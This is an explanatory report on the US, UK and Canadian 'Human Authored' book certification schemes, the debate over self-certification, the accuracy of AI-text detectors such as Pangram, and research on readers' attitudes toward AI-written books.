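Amazon and the Guild conflict most sharply over an author's draft whose sentences AI rewrote. Amazon counts the rewriting as assistance, so the author has nothing to declare. The Guild refuses the mark because AI wrote much of the final wording. Even if Amazon published every answer it receives from publishers, the book would still carry no AI notice. The public label Rasenberger wants would therefore miss some books she considers ineligible for the Guild's mark, unless Amazon also changed its definition of assistance.

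Books with a few sentences rewritten by AI are harder to judge. The Guild's definition allows a trivial amount of AI text, and three sentences in a long novel would seem trivial. But in its guidance the Guild rules out "using AI to rewrite full sentences" and doesn't specify how many. An author who accepts occasional suggestions from a grammar program may not know when her book no longer qualifies.

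The outlined novel also needs no declaration to Amazon. It would have qualified for the Guild's mark in March 2026, but it now breaks at least the spirit of the mark's rules if the outline supplied the characters and main events.

Amazon requires a declaration for the heavily edited AI draft, and the Guild withholds its mark. But the Guild's definition is open to argument if the author replaced every sentence. None of the program's wording would then remain, and her eligibility would depend on how much of the plot and structure she had kept.

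Amazon is stricter than the Guild about disclosing AI covers, since its rule applies to images as well as text. The Guild's definition does not extend to cover art, so a book with an AI cover can fully meet it. The Guild nevertheless answers "No" when asked whether authors can use AI for covers, and says that putting the mark on an AI cover goes against its usage guidelines. Those guidelines contained no such rule in August. The Guild also does not explain whether the author could print the mark on the copyright page instead of the cover.

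### The British and Canadian schemes

British writers' organisations were interested from the start. In The Bookseller's *US Authors Guild launches Human Authored certification in battle against AI-generated books*, Richard Combes of the collecting society ALCS called for "similar ideas" in the UK. The Society of Authors, the British writers' union, developed its own scheme with the Guild and launched it at the London Book Fair in March 2026. The Society described it as "an important sticking plaster" while AI content went unlabelled, according to a Guardian editorial excerpted by Currier (2026).

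The service is free, as the Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026) noted, but only members of Britain's Society of Authors can use it. They can register books published since 2020, and by 10 September more than 1,400 authors had joined and registered over 2,000 books, according to Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026). The British scheme had thus attracted almost half as many authors in six months as the American one had in its first 14 months. The Society hopes to include illustrated works and eventually to admit non-members. In June it presented the scheme in Brussels to writers' organisations from 27 countries, hoping that some would start their own.

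The Writers' Union of Canada did so in late November, after about six months of legal and design work. John Degen, who worked on the scheme, reported in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), published in his newsletter The Book (and Bird) Room, that close to 100 authors had registered by the morning after the launch. He had registered his own mystery novel under the British scheme in May. The Canadian scheme is also limited to members and to books published since 2020. The union's *Human Authored Program* page explains the cut-off by saying that non-human writing hardly existed before then.

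| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | January 2025 | March 2026 | November 2026 |
| Who can apply | Any author of a book published there | Members of the Society of Authors | Members of the Writers' Union |
| Which books | Any date, including unpublished | 2020 onwards | 2020 onwards, single author only |
| Planning with AI | Only at a very high level | Brainstorming allowed | Brainstorming and outlining allowed |

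All three schemes rely on a signed declaration. According to *AI and Copyright*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, British authors declare that they did not use a generative AI model to produce the work, although they may use one for "assistive purposes" such as spelling, brainstorming or research. Canadian authors declare that the text is their own "intellectual creation" and that they did not produce it by prompting AI. The Canadian definition makes no exception for small amounts of generated text. It allows grammar checkers and any other use of AI that "does not generate text", and gives outlining as an example.

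The Canadian declaration, like the American one, applies only to the text. A picture book can qualify whatever the source of its illustrations, and a translator can register her translation separately from the original, according to the Writers' Union of Canada's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Union does not advise on whether a particular book qualifies, so authors have to judge for themselves.

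The British and Canadian rules on planning resemble those the Guild had in March 2026 but has since abandoned. The Guild decides eligibility by where a book is published, not where its author lives. A Canadian novelist who built her plot with AI but wrote the prose herself could use the mark on her Toronto edition, while her New York edition would fall outside the spirit of the Guild's rules.

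## The dispute over self-certification, 2026

When the Guild opened the Human Authored mark to non-members in March 2026, Jane Friedman wrote in her newsletter that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". Rasenberger defended the mark in a long letter, which Friedman published on her blog alongside her own objections. Friedman disclosed that she belongs to the Guild and has a marketing partnership with it for her newsletter, ties that would probably bias her in the Guild's favour if they biased her at all.

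### What a signed promise is worth

Friedman was less worried about scammers than about legitimate authors who are not entirely honest about using AI. At a writers' conference that month, she had talked with small presses that run their authors' manuscripts through Pangram. Her "hunch" was that the share of works containing some AI-generated or AI-assisted text was approaching 25 to 50 per cent, particularly in nonfiction. Her estimate is an impression from a few conversations, and some of those authors may have used AI only in ways their contracts allowed.

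Rasenberger replied that most authors are honest and also worry about liability. An author who registers a book knowing that it contains AI-generated text breaks the licence agreement, infringes the Guild's trademark and probably commits consumer fraud. Rasenberger wrote that few people would risk owing "hundreds of thousands of dollars" to get a certificate. The Authors Guild also compares the licence to a publishing contract, in which the author warrants that the book is her original work and the publisher signs without checking.

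The comparison is fair for the paperwork, but a publisher also has an editor who works through the manuscript and can cancel the book if something looks wrong. A buyer has no contract with the author and sees only the finished text. Some publishers have also stopped relying on the warranty alone. Friedman (2026) argued in *Why the AI Detection Scandals Will End* that agents and publishers "can't take writers' word for it" any longer. Others still rely on it. In *Publishers rely on trust, not tech, to ensure books aren't AI-generated* (McGrath, 2026), Alana Wilcox of the Canadian publisher Coach House Books said that her company asks writers to be upfront about AI because it considers the detection tools unreliable.

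The Guild says it will find violations through its own monitoring and through reports from authors and readers. This should work against people who copy the logo without a licence, because their books will be missing from the public database. It is much weaker against an author who registered properly and lied, because her book is in the database and the best evidence against her, such as old drafts and chatbot logs, is on her own computer. The Guild could sue to get that evidence, but that would cost far more than most self-published books earn. The Guild's FAQ describes enforcement in the future tense and mentions no case in which it has withdrawn a certification or sued anyone.

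The licence does give the Guild a cheaper remedy. *Dear Author, Are You Human?*, an article on the scam-warning blog Writer Beware, quotes a clause requiring the author to stop using the mark as soon as a book fails to meet the standard. If the Guild asks, she must also tell distributors and customers that the book did not qualify. That would embarrass an author with a reputation to protect, but the Guild would still have to show that AI wrote the text.

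Writer Beware also objects that such marks are "deceptive by their very nature", because buyers will assume that somebody has checked the book. The Guild explains on its website that authors certify their own books, but buyers cannot tell from the logo that the Guild has not read the book.

### *Shy Girl* and honest mistakes

In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl*, planned for April, and stopped selling the British edition. A New York Times reporter had brought Hachette evidence that the book appeared to be AI-generated, and the company announced its decision later that day. Ballard told the newspaper that she had not used AI herself, but that someone she hired to edit the book had. The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* asked what evidence the reporter had supplied, how Hachette had reviewed the text and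 whether Ballard had been able to respond.

The novelist Andrea Bartz used Ballard's case to criticize the Guild's mark. In a newspaper essay that she quotes in *So...how can you prove your work's not AI-generated?*, she wrote that the mark "lacks teeth" and that Ballard could in theory have put it on her cover. Bartz later regretted some of the wording and said the truth was more complicated.

If Ballard's account is right, she could even have signed the Guild's warranty in good faith. In her letter, Rasenberger refers to liability for a book the author "knows" contains AI-generated text, but the FAQ treats any such book as a breach and does not mention knowledge. Fear of liability cannot stop authors from signing a false certificate they believe is true. A reader who commented on Friedman's post noted that a manuscript may take years and pass through several editors, so its author may not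 remember, or may never have known, where AI changed a paragraph.

### Rival schemes and the accuracy of detectors

Friedman contrasted the Guild's mark with Verify My Writing, a service that runs a manuscript through Pangram and gives it a "human score" from 0 to 100. A score of at least 95 earns a "certified human written" seal. According to Writer Beware, the scan costs up to $90 and the certificates cost another $10.

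Earlier rivals have struggled. The Authenticity Initiative charged $50 a year for a seal based on a pledge, and had still not produced its promised catalogue by January 2026. Authortegrity planned to combine a detector with identity checks and evidence such as early drafts. It would have called a book human-authored even if a person had created only half of it. Its app was "on hold until further notice" by January 2026.

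Rasenberger told Friedman that no detector was accurate enough for the Guild's purposes, and that the Guild might use one later but would probably have to raise its fees to do so. In May the Guild tested five detectors on ten articles from 2022 or earlier on its website. According to the Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026), Sidekicker.ai rated every article at least 71% AI-written, and ZeroGPT rated an obituary of Joan Didion 66%. Pangram rated all ten 0%.

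The Guild nevertheless concluded that detectors cannot distinguish a skilled writer from a machine that has learned to imitate one. Pangram's results in the Guild's own test contradict this, although the test covered only ten articles. The Guild also tested no AI-written text, so it could not measure how much of it each detector misses.

Larger tests have also found very few false positives, meaning human texts that a detector wrongly flags as AI.

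| Who tested Pangram | Version | Human texts | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authors Guild, May 2026 | Not given | 10 articles | 0 |
| Epoch AI, June 2026 | 3.3.2 | 495 passages of about 500 words | 0 |
| Desai and colleagues, November 2026 | 4.1 | 9,687 documents | 0 |

Epoch AI is a research group with no stated link to Pangram. *Frontier models need only one text*, by Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), reports the largest test, and one of its co-authors works for Pangram's maker. A test of 9,687 documents could find no errors even if the true error rate were as high as about 0.03%. According to The Decoder (2026), Pangram says version 4 makes one mistake in 24,000 documents. Chakrabarty and colleagues used version 3.3 in their study of 14,419 novels, and they cite a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate (AI texts it misses) of 0.14%.

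These rates are per test text, and the texts in the independent tests were hundreds of words long, not whole books. Because Pangram labels each passage separately, a novel gives it many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a novel has 300 passages, the error rate for each is 0.04% and the errors are independent. The chance that Pangram flags at least one passage of a wholly human book is then

1 − (1 − 0.0004)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.113, or about 11%.

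The result depends heavily on how many flagged passages it takes to fail a book. The last column applies each rule to 5,000 human-written books, the number of titles the Guild had certified by March.

| A book fails if Pangram flags | Human books that fail | Out of 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one passage | 11.3% | 565 |
| At least two | 0.7% | 33 |
| At least three | 0.03% | 1 |
| More than 25% of passages | Practically none | 0 |

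In practice, a detector's errors probably cluster in certain books, because an author's habits of style run through her whole book. In that case fewer human-written books would have any flagged passages, but a few would have many, so a cautious scheme would require more than three flagged passages. It would also need a rule for which labels count. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that Pangram rarely labelled pre-ChatGPT essays as "AI", but that its false-positive rate was much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels.

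Pangram could therefore catch authors who certify books containing whole chapters written by AI, while wrongly flagging few others. It is less suited to enforcing the Guild's standard, which allows only a trivial amount of AI text. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the AI editing passes a certain threshold, so it can miss light rewriting. It also misses some text that AI writes from scratch. In Epoch AI's test, it detected all 297 passages generated from a simple prompt, but it missed 10% of the passages in which a model imitated a particular author after reading five samples, though only 1% of the imitations in fiction.

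Pangram also cannot help enforce the Guild's newer rule against AI plots, because it analyses only the prose. General-purpose models can now assess both, but the choice of model matters. Desai and colleagues asked models who had written a text and who had thought of its ideas. When people had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated 98% of the time, but Gemini 4 Argon did so only 30% of the time. The sample was small and consisted of short texts, not novels.

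Cost is a smaller obstacle than Rasenberger suggested. At Pangram's standard price of five cents per 100 words, scanning an 80,000-word novel costs $40, four times the Guild's fee for non-members, but Desai and colleagues found GPT-6.1 Sol about as accurate at less than a tenth of the price. If its cost rises in proportion to length, scanning the same novel would cost about $3.

By late 2026, false alarms were no longer a convincing reason to avoid detectors altogether. The Guild could scan registered books and question authors whose books scored high, without letting the software decide. This would give dishonest authors some reason to fear discovery, though it would not prove that the other books fully met the Guild's definition.

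### The Guild's advice to publishers

The Guild is cautious partly because it also defends authors accused of using AI. In May it told publishers never to rely exclusively on detectors, and said they should disclose their methods and give authors a full opportunity to defend themselves. It also said that cancelling a contract solely because of accusations or detector scores would be a material breach. In the autumn it published *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026), which noted that publishers had already cancelled several books for ostensibly containing AI-generated text.

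Authors given an opportunity to defend themselves may still struggle to do so. In *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, Friedman (2026) described an author whose agent dropped her after a British publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. The author produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans, but these did not remove the suspicion. Friedman thought such material proves little, since a writer can give her notes and drafts to a chatbot and have it repair the plot or finish the book. Drafts can also count against an author. Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher dropped him after finding signs of AI in early versions of his novel.

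The same problem would arise if the Guild questioned a certified author, because neither side could easily prove whether she had told the truth. A story that won a regional round of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize scored 100% AI on Pangram. The organisers cleared its author of misconduct, and the story later won the overall prize.

Nobody seems to have tested these disputes in court. Friedman noted in November that no author had sued a publisher, an agent or a detection company, and that no organisation with lawyers, such as the Guild, had taken up a case. She suggested that the expense and the prospect of handing over private files deter authors. Lynch (2026) reports in *The detection wars* that Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors, wants due process for accused writers and considers it far more important than certifying books as "human-made".

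### Labelling the AI books instead

Other critics told Friedman that the Guild's system should label AI-generated books instead of human-written ones. One author asked whether bookshop customers would assume every book without the mark was AI-generated. Rasenberger herself would prefer labels on AI books.

If most human authors adopted the mark, the worry about unmarked books would grow, because buyers could reasonably start to wonder about the rest, including older books whose authors had never applied. Even without the mark, readers already accuse books of being AI-generated. Victor Dibia, an independent researcher, found Amazon reviewers who suspected AI in books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Dibia concluded in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) that some people use "AI-generated" to mean formulaic.

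The Guild says it has fought since 2023 for laws that require disclosure. The version of Senator Schatz's bill that Rasenberger backed lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended. Even if such a bill passed, a notice attached to a chatbot's answer could disappear when the user pasted the text into a manuscript. Buyers would benefit more from a law that required shops to display what publishers tell them.

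A label for AI books would need checking even more than the Guild's mark does, because a seller of AI books has good reason to lie about who wrote them and a human author has little. Damon Freeman, who created Authortegrity, told Writer Beware that he would ideally have labelled the AI books, but that their producers were unlikely to submit them. A legal penalty would give producers some reason to be honest, though somebody would still have to find the false declarations.

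### Whether readers care

Friedman's broadest objection was that the mark has "negligible value in the market". She knew of no study showing that certification made a book more valuable, and she saw little enthusiasm among publishers. She suspected that the mark appealed mainly to authors who were angry about AI or insecure about their careers. Her copyeditor, Nicole Klungle, disagreed. Klungle reads a lot of fiction through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, and said she would "absolutely value" a signal that a person had written the whole book.

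Amazon reviews offer some evidence of what bothers readers. Dibia collected 863 reviews of one to three stars, covering 78 bestsellers in eight categories, and 38 of the reviews (4.4%) appeared to allege AI authorship. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but that was 13 of only 37 reviews, covering three titles. It was below 6% in every other category. Dibia deliberately oversampled prominent critical reviews, so these shares do not show how many readers suspected AI authorship.

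Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation, which suggests that many were unhappy with the book itself, not only with how it was made. The suspicion had no visible effect on sales. Books with such reviews had a median rank of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, against 7.0 for the others (lower is better), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Dibia sampled only books near the top of the lists, so he could not have seen a book whose sales had collapsed.

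Experiments show more clearly that labels change people's judgments. Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. In another study, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when the paintings were described as AI-generated. Readers also preferred news articles with a human byline to identical ones labelled as computer-written.

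Without labels, the preference can reverse. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, who later worked on the study of Amazon novels, had readers compare passages by AI and by writers with graduate training in creative writing, without knowing which was which. The readers preferred the work of models that had trained on authors' books. In an earlier experiment with poetry, readers identified the AI poems correctly less than half the time and rated them higher for rhythm and beauty.

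These results support Rasenberger's claim that readers care who wrote a text, and they suggest that many cannot tell from reading it. They also weaken the idea that a human mark guarantees better prose. However, most of the experiments tested a warning about AI rather than a badge for human work, and they measured opinions, not purchases. People who rate a painting lower because it is labeled as AI may still buy a cheap thriller without checking for a human mark.

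No published study has measured whether the Human Authored mark affects sales. The Guild's database identifies the certified books, so a researcher with daily sales figures could compare them with similar uncertified ones. Authors who apply for the mark may already sell more or market their books harder, and a fair comparison would have to account for that. A trial that showed shoppers the same book with and without the logo would avoid that problem.
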